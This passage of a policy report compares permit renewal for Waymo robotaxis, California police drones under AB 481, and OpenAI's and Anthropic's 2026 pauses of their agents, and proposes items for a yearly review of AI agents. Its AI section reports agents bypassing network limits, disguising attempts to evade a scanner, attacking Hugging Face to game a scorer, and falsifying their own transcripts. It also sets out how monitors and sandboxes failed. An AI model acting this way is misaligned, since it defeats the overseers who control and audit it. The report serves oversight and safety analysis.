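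If the vendor that hosts the invoice agent also keeps its logs, the company using the agent is in the same position as the DMV. The company can require the vendor to copy each log entry, as it is created, to storage that the vendor cannot alter. Doing this for cars would be expensive and intrusive, because their cameras record everyone on the street. A narrower rule could require the car to automatically upload its recordings from the minute before and the minutes after any collision, so that the DMV would have the evidence before anyone at the company had decided how to present it.

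### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV can now restrict a permit when a full suspension would go further than necessary. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours, keep them off certain types of road or out of certain weather, or require a person to be in the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on speed, which the rules do not list, but the rules allow restrictions beyond those listed.

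A company with a deployment permit normally gets 30 days' notice of a restriction. The DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

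Local emergency officials can impose a much shorter restriction. If they declare an area off limits during a fire, for example, the company has two minutes after receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the company's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. After a software update, the cars began returning to freeways in July.

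The problem recurred within four months. On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Officers had to block it with their cars, and a video of the encounter spread widely online.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. The cars must be able to detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Freedom Bunker says the order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. The DMV also told CBS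 that the November incidents happened despite a "prior restriction". It is unclear what that restriction was, so the order may not have been the first use of the new powers.

Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo's taxis still use surface streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two more safety recalls within days of the ban.

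The DMV acted on near misses this time. Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, whereas Cruise lost its permits only after one of its cars seriously injured someone. The DMV also acted despite Waymo's overall safety record. Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. Both figures are averages over all of Waymo's driving, most of which involves no closed freeway lanes, so they are of little use for judging the danger to road crews.

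Raw crash counts are even less useful. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That share mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, and the count does not show who was at fault.

A ban limited to freeways is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from high speed, but less so if the software has trouble recognizing closures anywhere, because city streets have construction zones too. Slower traffic makes severe injuries less likely on city streets, but the DMV will need to check whether similar incursions are happening where Waymo still operates.

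Waymo announced the May pause itself and brought the cars back after its own software update. The November ban, by contrast, ends only when the DMV is satisfied, and the rules do not specify how much evidence that takes. To add freeways to its permit for the first time, a company must drive at least 25,000 test miles. To regain them after a restriction, it must submit data describing how it fixed the problem, but there is no minimum mileage.

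The most relevant data will be hard to collect. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, but a careful specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane. The DMV would then have to judge from simulations and takeovers what the car would have done alone. Relying on that kind of judgment was one of the weaknesses of the old disengagement reports.

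## Police robots and drones in California: a yearly public vote

Under California's Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in January 2022, a police department needs its city council's approval to use certain equipment, including robots and drones. The council must review that approval at least once a year and hold a public vote on whether to renew it. By contrast, a driverless taxi fleet in the state can run for years on a permit with no renewal date.

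Officers control most of these robots and drones remotely, so the council is mainly judging how people use a tool. The case is still useful for thinking about AI agents because the law sets out a full yearly renewal process, including the evidence the police must supply and what the council must do when equipment fails the test.

### The test for renewal

The law, California's *Government Code Sections 7070 to 7075*, classes uncrewed air and ground vehicles as "military equipment", along with armored vehicles, tear gas and some rifles. The county's board of supervisors, rather than a city council, decides for a county sheriff.

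A department first writes a policy on each type of equipment, covering what officers may use it for, what it costs, what training they need and who checks that they follow the rules. It has to publish the policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The council can approve the policy only if it finds that:

- the equipment is necessary, because no reasonable alternative can achieve the same objective of officer and civilian safety
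- the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety, civil rights and civil liberties
- any purchase is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives
- past use complied with the policy in force at the time, or the department has corrected any violations and ensured future compliance

Each year, the council applies these standards again to each type of equipment, using a report from the police. If a type fails, the council must either refuse to renew its authorization or require policy changes that fix the problem, such as banning a particular use or requiring a senior officer's permission.

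The law does not specify whether a department has to ground its drones if the council misses a yearly vote. When the law took effect, departments had to stop using equipment they already owned if the council did not approve it within 180 days of receiving the policy, but no such rule applies to later years. In Richmond, council members spent more than two hours on the police report and ran out of time to vote, according to the Grandview Independent's *Richmond council leaves police equipment report unresolved after meeting*. A motion to finish the agenda the following week failed.

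### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

In 2022, San Francisco's police proposed a policy that would let them use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. They wanted to be able to send a robot carrying explosives towards a violent suspect, but had no plans to fit robots with guns. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved the proposal 8 to 3.

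Protests followed, and a week later the board reversed itself, prohibited the lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. It approved the rest of the policy on 13 December. Opponents had time to organize because a San Francisco ordinance needs two votes at separate meetings. The board now renews the policy by resolution, which it can pass in a single vote, so a careless renewal would not face a second vote like the one that stopped the lethal use of robots.

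The San Francisco police posted their first yearly report in June 2024, though it was due by January, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*. The committee is a Quaker organization that campaigns against the militarization of police. Supervisor Dean Preston had sent the police chief a formal complaint in May, *Letter of Inquiry Regarding SFPD Compliance With Assembly Bill 481* (2024). The report disclosed that officers had used robots while serving search warrants and that the department wanted a robot dog, as 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) described.

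The American Friends Service Committee also accused the department of acquiring drones before the board had approved a policy for them. At a public meeting, the San Francisco Police Department (2024) replied that it had submitted a drone policy in June 2024, but it did not address whether it had acquired the drones first. The board later approved the policy.

### What the supervisors could learn in 2026

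The latest report is the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The first column below lists everything the law requires such a report to contain for each type of equipment over the previous calendar year.

| Required content | Ground robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| How and why police used the equipment | "ThrowBots" used 7 times, in tactical operations and searches; other robots used only in training | About 1,122 deployments from January to August, including training |
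| Complaints and concerns | None | None |
| Results of internal audits, violations, and action taken | No violations found | No violations found |
| Yearly cost, and source of next year's funds | $1,445, from the department's budget | $5,277,107, from a donation |
| Quantity owned | 17 | 98 |
| Quantity the police plan to acquire | None, unless a robot breaks | More drones, including two new models, but no number |

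The entry on ground robots is reasonably informative. A supervisor could learn that officers rarely used them outside training, and that nobody was hurt when they did. The $1,445 covers only maintenance, though the law also requires police to report staff and training costs.

The drone entry is much weaker. It leaves out four months of the year and does not separate training flights from police work. It also gives one total for seven models, although the law defines a type of equipment by its model number. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (July 2026) reported about 700 launches a month, almost three times the previous year's rate. That implies roughly 240 a month in 2025, but the police figure works out to 140. The two sources may count flights differently, or flights may have risen sharply in the months the police report omitted.

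The report gives the audit results in one sentence, without identifying the auditors or how many flights they examined, so "no violations" could mean that they checked every flight or only a few. The department publishes its flight logs online, and a supervisor with enough time could have examined those. Elsewhere, the report states that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024", although it covers 2025. Somebody probably copied the sentence from the previous report.

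Even a complete report would not have given the board enough evidence. The supervisors have to decide whether drones are necessary for safety, but the law does not require the police to compare them with alternatives or measure their effect. A February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, found that drones sent ahead of officers can shorten response times, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). The study found no evidence that drones reduce police shootings or the overall use of force, or that they help police solve more cases. The 2025 report contained nothing that would have helped a supervisor weigh that finding against the department's claims.

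The law also requires at least one well-publicized public meeting within 30 days of the report's release. San Francisco held two in February, one online, and received no feedback at either, according to slides in the San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026). On 30 June, more than five months after the report came out, the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to renew. Their resolution, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026), approves the report and the continued use of all the equipment in it, but does not include a finding on each type.

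By then, the newest drone figures were ten months old. In August, the department had 103 drones and ten launch sites, according to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). KTVU reported that hours of drone footage had been accessible through a web link until the police discovered it and cut off access. The supervisors may not see an official account of the breach until the next yearly report, in 2027.

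### Votes in other cities

No statewide count of these votes is known, and neither is any case of a council refusing to renew a robot or drone at the yearly vote. The known votes range from unanimous to close:

- Oceanside's council unanimously renewed its policy in June 2026 and let the police add two drones to their 16, as The Coast News' *Oceanside police add two drones to military-grade inventory* (2026) reported.
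- Chico's council approved a list of possible purchases that included three drones by 4 votes to 3, according to ChicoSol's *Chico PD gets military equipment proposal through Council*.
- Los Angeles came closer to refusing some of its equipment. In December 2025 its council voted 8 to 4 to let police keep tear gas and launchers that fire foam bullets, as LAist reported.

Councils do sometimes ask for more. In 2024, Sacramento's city council approved its policy but told the police to work with a city commission on unanswered questions, such as what would happen to an officer who broke the rules, according to CapRadio's *Sacramento City Council unanimously approves military equipment policy for the first time* (2024).

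A yearly review can also loosen controls. In April 2026 Chula Vista's council let police buy more of any equipment it had already approved, without a new vote, in "rare and exigent circumstances" such as riots. The city manager must approve each purchase. KPBS's *Chula Vista changes rules on when police can buy military equipment* (2026) reported that the change passed with little discussion, and that a local civil rights group objected because the policy did not define "exigent". Berkeley's policy defines the term as an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

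### Missing reports

Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments for *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, a study for the American Friends Service Committee. Only 7 sheriffs and 16 police departments, about a fifth of the total, had posted a policy and every yearly report since 2022. At least 12 agencies had posted no report. Many of the posted reports left out what police had used the equipment for.

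This standard is too strict for some agencies. San Francisco's board approved its first policy in December 2022, so the police did not owe a report until the following winter. Some agencies may also have sent their council a report without posting it online, although the law requires both. But official audits have found similar problems. The Los Angeles City Controller's *LAPD's Compliance with Military Equipment State Law AB 481* found that the city's police failed to detail when, why and how they had used their equipment.

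The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) concluded that the department was complying with the law. Police leaders had requested the audit because the department had needed to correct equipment counts it had already published. The auditor found that scattered records made it difficult to establish what the department owned.

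Santa Ana's police presented several years of overdue reports to the city council at a single meeting in August 2025. The police chief blamed changes of leadership, including three city managers in 2024, according to New University's *Santa Ana Police Department addresses inefficiently reporting military equipment usage* (2025). The department had kept using its equipment while the reports were overdue. AB 481 contains no penalty for a missing report, so enforcement depends on the council, which had failed to notice or object.

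### Burden and formality

Police have some grounds for finding the process burdensome. The Sacramento auditor wrote that agencies across the state were struggling to meet the law's requirements, and Sacramento's police have changed how they compile the report every year. Departments must work out the staff cost of each type of equipment, but many omit it, probably because it is hard to calculate. A robot that officers use seven times a year needs the same report as a drone fleet that flies every day. Richmond's police chief also objected to calling any of his department's equipment "military". In Oceanside, a resident told the council that publishing inventories and purchase plans was "self-sabotage" because criminals could read them.

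Critics can point to poorly attended meetings and easy votes. Only nine people attended Chula Vista's first forum, which the police held in their own building during working hours, and the next was nearly empty. The American Friends Service Committee (2025) argues that councils must not approve a report that breaks the law, yet San Francisco's supervisors unanimously accepted one that omitted a third of the year's drone flights by date. The police often depend on the equipment by the time of the vote, so refusal is unlikely in any city.

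Both complaints are partly right. Departments spend a lot of effort counting equipment, while councils get little evidence on whether it is needed. The Sacramento auditor recommended that the council choose specific figures for the police to report and allow more time to review them. These changes might make the report more useful without making it longer.

Low attendance does not prove that the public is indifferent. In October 2026, residents packed a meeting of San Francisco's Police Commission, an appointed body that sets department policy, to argue about new drone rules. As in 2022, they had a concrete proposal to oppose. The commission approved the rules with one dissenting vote, according to CBS News' *San Francisco Police Commission meets over drone-related privacy issues*. The rules prohibit general surveillance and limit most video storage to 30 days, but omit the warrant requirement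 some speakers wanted.

### Drones that need less piloting

Chula Vista already sends automated drones to routine emergency calls ahead of officers. CalMatters reported that the chief executive of Skydio, which supplies drones to the San Francisco and Los Angeles police, has described software that would analyze incoming emergency calls and recommend sending an autonomous drone. In San Francisco, pilots at a central office still fly drones that launch from docks around the city.

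The wording of AB 481 may not fit autonomous systems well. The law covers "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, and an amendment that took effect in January 2025 kept those words. A department could argue that a drone that flies itself has no remote pilot, though the argument would be weak if an officer can still take over the drone. A council can also bring any other equipment under the law if it decides the equipment needs more oversight.

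Software updates are a more immediate problem because the law defines a type by its model number. A drone therefore remains the same type after an update that lets it choose its own route or follow a person without a pilot. Police still need new approval to use equipment "in a manner" the council has not approved, and greater autonomy arguably qualifies, but someone in the department has to recognize the change and report it. The law lets local governments add their own requirements, so a council could avoid relying on the department's judgment by stating in its policy which tasks a drone may perform without a pilot.

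## AI developers' own agents in 2026: access withdrawn and restored

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each withdrew permission for their most capable agents to work inside the company after incidents, and later restored most of it. Both companies decide for themselves whether to allow this work, whereas California police need a public vote each year to keep their drones. No end date forced any of the 2026 decisions, and most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies' own posts.

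### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the failures that followed.

In one failure, the model was told to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions for participants to publish them. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other developers had already seen the idea and used it. In the other failure, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain private answers submitted by other systems, and the model disguised its next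 attempt to evade the scanner.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a fuller view of each session. The main addition was a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, not just individual actions.

When the monitor detects signs that the model may be evading a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then decides whether the work continues, but is also the person who most wants the task finished. A colleague with no stake in the task would be a better judge of serious alerts.

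Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but it gave no figures. The replay could not reproduce each task exactly, so the model did not always attempt the same actions.

OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity, which looks too low. In one case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine. Only a timeout prevented this, and rating a near miss like this by its actual result understates its severity.

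OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment changes the evidence that justified restoring access, so it should prompt another replay.

### The Hugging Face attack and its outside readers

OpenAI also ran agents in tests, outside employees' sessions. In early July the company began testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and on 11 July agents in those tests began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain such models.

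OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had paused training for two weeks. OpenAI also decided that, for future alerts, staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The company also let outsiders read the agents' records. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

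According to a detailed account based on these records, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an unintentionally impossible task. The attack grew out of their attempts to fool the program that scored them.

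Investigators could also infer a motive from the agents' written reasoning, which they could not have done from a list of network connections. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. They also assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never set up that check.

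But agents had also studied how to alter their own transcripts. The investigators found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. That figure excludes any falsifications that went undetected.

The record also limited the investigation. It lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They never found out why so many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their original plan allowed only one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they noted gaps.

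OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, excluding earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its planned repairs. OpenAI traced the attack to a research model that it had begun training in May or June, so the investigators were most likely to find a cause in the training incidents they could not examine. METR wants a full investigation to establish whether training reinforced the behavior and whether the planned repairs would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

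OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether OpenAI could safely restart them.

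### Anthropic's tests and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluation transcripts. The review began on 23 July, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

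The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure what they could do. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

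Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what the company had paused and reopened. Besides the tests, it had paused some environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| Activity | Status on 31 August | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hacking tests | Running again | A program blocks suspected escapes; high-risk tests have stronger isolation |
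| External hacking tests of unreleased models | Running again | Testers follow new rules |
| Most reinforcement learning | Running again | An adapted blocking program watches the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk training environments | Closed | A person must first review them |
| Other high-risk training environments | Closed | They need an updated blocking program |

During the pause, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), although models had used several faulty configurations. The new blocking program stops a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It is stricter than OpenAI's session monitor, which lets the user continue after an alert.

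Anthropic asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check the sandbox before every evaluation, state the permitted targets in each prompt and monitor runs as they happen. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because the Hugging Face attack began with agents that had impossible tasks.

Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR but reopened the tests before the review took place, relying on its own reading of the transcripts. It later acknowledged that it had found no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a badly configured task with no permitted solution.

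Anthropic had already done something closer to a renewal in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

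An experiment supports being strict about this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic offers the training only as a partial explanation for them.

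### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant the agent to have no access to the live internet. An alert followed about 15 minutes later, and a person began examining it within another three minutes, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

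The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI had announced in August, the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

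OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. OpenAI's search of its records undermined the second by showing that agents had reached outside services before and that the monitor had not always assigned those cases the expected severity rating. In some cases, OpenAI had taken an agent's failure to get the information it was searching for as a sign that it had not reached an outside service.

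OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to make further attempts to break its own defenses. Its public promise was vaguer and depended on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot check. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

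Teams of agents then tried to escape from OpenAI's research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

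OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think the pause was still in force. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

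The affected model did not return to training, even though its training had already correctly penalized the behavior. Frontier training remains cut off from the live internet, so agents practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI may restore wider access when its safeguards improve, but it has not said how much improvement would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

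OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and is still searching its older records. One agent got into an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced public model. This withheld a permission, whereas the pauses had withdrawn permissions already in use. OpenAI said it shelved the model because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

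OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg reported improvements in professional work such as slides and spreadsheets, but these do not show how far the new model has overcome the fault that stopped the earlier one. As of early December 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra was not known to have been released, and OpenAI was not known to have paused its frontier training again.

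The day after the release, OpenAI described its procedure for such decisions. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it moves to outside customers. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. These reviews do not themselves require another review once customers are using the model.

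### Reviews on a schedule

Companies and legislators are now adding scheduled reviews to these event-triggered ones. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

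The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another disclosure in the report. Filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, so the gap was still open when Anthropic made its February assessment. Regular reports can describe only problems that someone has looked for, and the August report covered the period up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began the transcript review that uncovered the April incident.

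In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who already knew a company's systems would have an advantage over METR's team, which had to learn the agents' vocabulary during three short visits. The value of these in-house evaluators will depend on who can remove text from their reports and whether they may examine planned repairs.

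Illinois has chosen a legal requirement. From 2028, its SB 315 will require the AI developers it covers to undergo a yearly independent audit.

Risk reports, embedded evaluators and yearly audits all examine a developer's practices. They can inform decisions about a particular model, but they do not by themselves renew its permission, just as a yearly FedRAMP assessment does not renew a federal agency's authorization. An auditor who visited OpenAI in early September could have found a monitor, human reviewers and a written 30-minute rule. Later that month, a training run continued for two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

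## What a review of a year's operations should cover

A yearly review needs evidence of what the system and its supervisors did during the term. A review that only confirms that the rules exist can miss that people don't follow one of them, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

The six cases suggest ten items to examine, though none covers all ten. In the table, "yes" means the rules require someone to examine or report the item, "part" means they cover some of it, and a dash means they do not explicitly require it. The last column shows what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to examine in 2026, since no outside rule set the terms of their reviews.

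| Item | Federal systems | Trading | Utah refills | Driverless cars | Police robots and drones | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system as authorized | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Part | Part |
| Amount of work, and conditions | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | – |
| Harm, near misses, complaints | Part | – | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Actions outside the scope | – | – | – | Part | Yes | Yes |
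| Human oversight | – | Part | Yes | Part | – | Part |
| Permissions never used | – | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Changes in law, threats, surroundings | Yes | Part | Part | – | – | Part |
| Last year's conditions met | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Benefits against the alternative | – | – | Part | – | Yes | – |
| Who produced the evidence | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | Part |

Only 14 of the 60 entries are a full yes, and no column has more than four. Each set of rules concentrates on what its drafters feared most, such as intruders in federal systems or harm to patients in Utah. Only the police law requires someone to decide whether the benefits justify the equipment. None of the cases requires a list of unused permissions. The police come closest, because a robot that stayed in storage all year should be easy to notice in their report.

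### The system and its workload

The review starts by comparing the running system's model, instructions, tools, permissions and suppliers with those in the authorization. Engineers should export the settings from every live copy, because a design document shows only what someone intended to install, and one copy may differ from the rest, as happened at Knight Capital.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends reviewing changes as they happen, with a lighter process for minor ones such as refinements to a prompt (the written instructions an agent works from). But a one-word edit to the invoice agent's prompt, from "draft the payment" to "send the payment", would give the agent control of the money. The yearly review should therefore compare the full current instructions with the version the company authorized.

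Outside suppliers may not disclose their changes. IMDA advises organizations to ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access history. If a supplier can't say which model ran on which dates, the reviewer can't attribute the year's record to a particular model.

The reviewer also needs to know how much work the system did under each set of conditions, which can keep the company from renewing permission for situations the system has rarely handled. Suppose the invoice agent made 60,000 payments, of which 59,400 went to familiar suppliers and only 600 to new accounts, where fraud is more likely. The company then has much less evidence about payments to new accounts than the total suggests. If the vendor replaced the model in October, even less of that evidence comes from the current model.

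To assess outcomes, the reviewer needs records from the people the system affects as well as from its owner. The agent's log may show a payment as complete while the supplier is still waiting for the money. Suppliers' complaints, returned payments and fraud reports from the bank would reveal such errors. The records should also include near misses, each rated by the harm it could have caused. A duplicate payment of $200,000 that failed only because the account was short of money is serious even though nobody lost anything.

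An absence of complaints may mean only that people didn't know where to complain. NIST's playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework suggests giving affected people ways to report problems and contest outcomes. IMDA wants users to have a human contact for each agent. A reviewer can send that contact a test complaint and time the reply.

### Scope and permissions

The review should cover actions the agent completed outside its authorized scope, which show that a control was missing or failed. It should also cover blocked attempts, because the agent tried to exceed its scope even though a control worked. If blocked attempts become more frequent during the year, the agent's behavior may have changed, even if no harm has occurred yet. The reviewer also has to ask how the company knows that an attempt failed, because OpenAI sometimes wrongly assumed that one had.

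IMDA describes a payroll agent whose transfer limits should be fairly easy to review. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, reauthorizes the agent before each monthly pay run. The human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. A yearly reviewer could compare each month's transfer limit with the amount actually transferred and notice, for example, that the limit rose every month while the payroll stayed flat. IMDA does not report how often the hardware has blocked an action.

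If the records show no violations, the agent may have behaved well or the monitoring may have missed something. Testing can help the reviewer tell which. At City Developments, a Singapore property company, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent with seven user accounts across four business areas. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirect questions about information those users weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorized users received. The invoice agent's reviewer could similarly ask a test copy to pay a supplier that isn't on its list.

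The reviewer needs a list of every permission the agent holds, with the date the agent last used it. Unused permissions are easy to find if the logs record each use. They usually don't help the company, and an intruder or a faulty agent could exploit them. Some should stay, such as the power to cancel a payment run in an emergency, so the owner should get a chance to argue for keeping each one.

IMDA recommends a central register of agents' identities and permissions, from which an organization can remove identities it no longer needs. That deals with abandoned agents, but an agent still in use could keep permissions it no longer needs for years. IMDA also advises against letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves. The yearly review should check this again, because the manager who set up the agent may have moved to a job with less access.

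### The people in charge

IMDA suggests testing whether human oversight works by measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or a very short response time may mean people approve requests without reading them. The override rate can be misleading on its own, because people also have little to override when the agent works well.

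Response times are more informative alongside the workload. If a clerk approves 400 payments in a day at four seconds each, the checking takes 27 minutes. If reading an invoice properly takes half a minute, it should have taken more than three hours. The number of agents per supervisor matters for the same reason. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. If the authorization assumed that a clerk would watch two agents and the clerk now watches ten, the company needs to reconsider the authorization.

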